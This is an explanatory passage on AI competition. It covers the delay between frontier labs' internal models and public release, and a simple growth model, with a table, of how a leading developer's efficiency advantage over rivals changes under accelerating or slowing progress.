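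Such delays already exist. The Indian Express reports that METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. The public, and most people who defend computer networks, had to use older models. A company can shorten the delay by giving defenders early access to its best models. But Rodriguez points out that each round of faster development leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build the next one.

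The third gap is between the leading developer and its rivals. One measure is how long freely downloadable models take to match the best proprietary ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated this delay at about three months on average. That estimate is a year old. It also covers only released models, so the leaders' real advantage was probably larger.

In the growth model, suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader three months later and learns nothing from the leader. If the leader's first doubling of efficiency takes three months, the leader will then be twice as efficient as the rival.

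| λ/β | Leader's advantage after its first doubling | After its tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1.0 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |

The leader's advantage grows only if progress accelerates, and even then not very quickly. After twenty doublings of efficiency, a millionfold increase, its advantage would be about elevenfold. If progress slows down, the rival almost catches up without any help. Hinton, Pachocki and the other researchers warn that a small lead could become a decisive one for a company or a country, and that the prospect alone might provoke an international conflict. In this model, a small lead would become decisive only if progress accelerated much more strongly than at λ/β = 1.2, or if the leader used its early advantage for something else, such as buying up the supply of chips.

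Rivals also learn from the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers and studying its products, which shortens the delay. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said one reason for removing so much of METR's evidence was the fear that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how large that lead has become.
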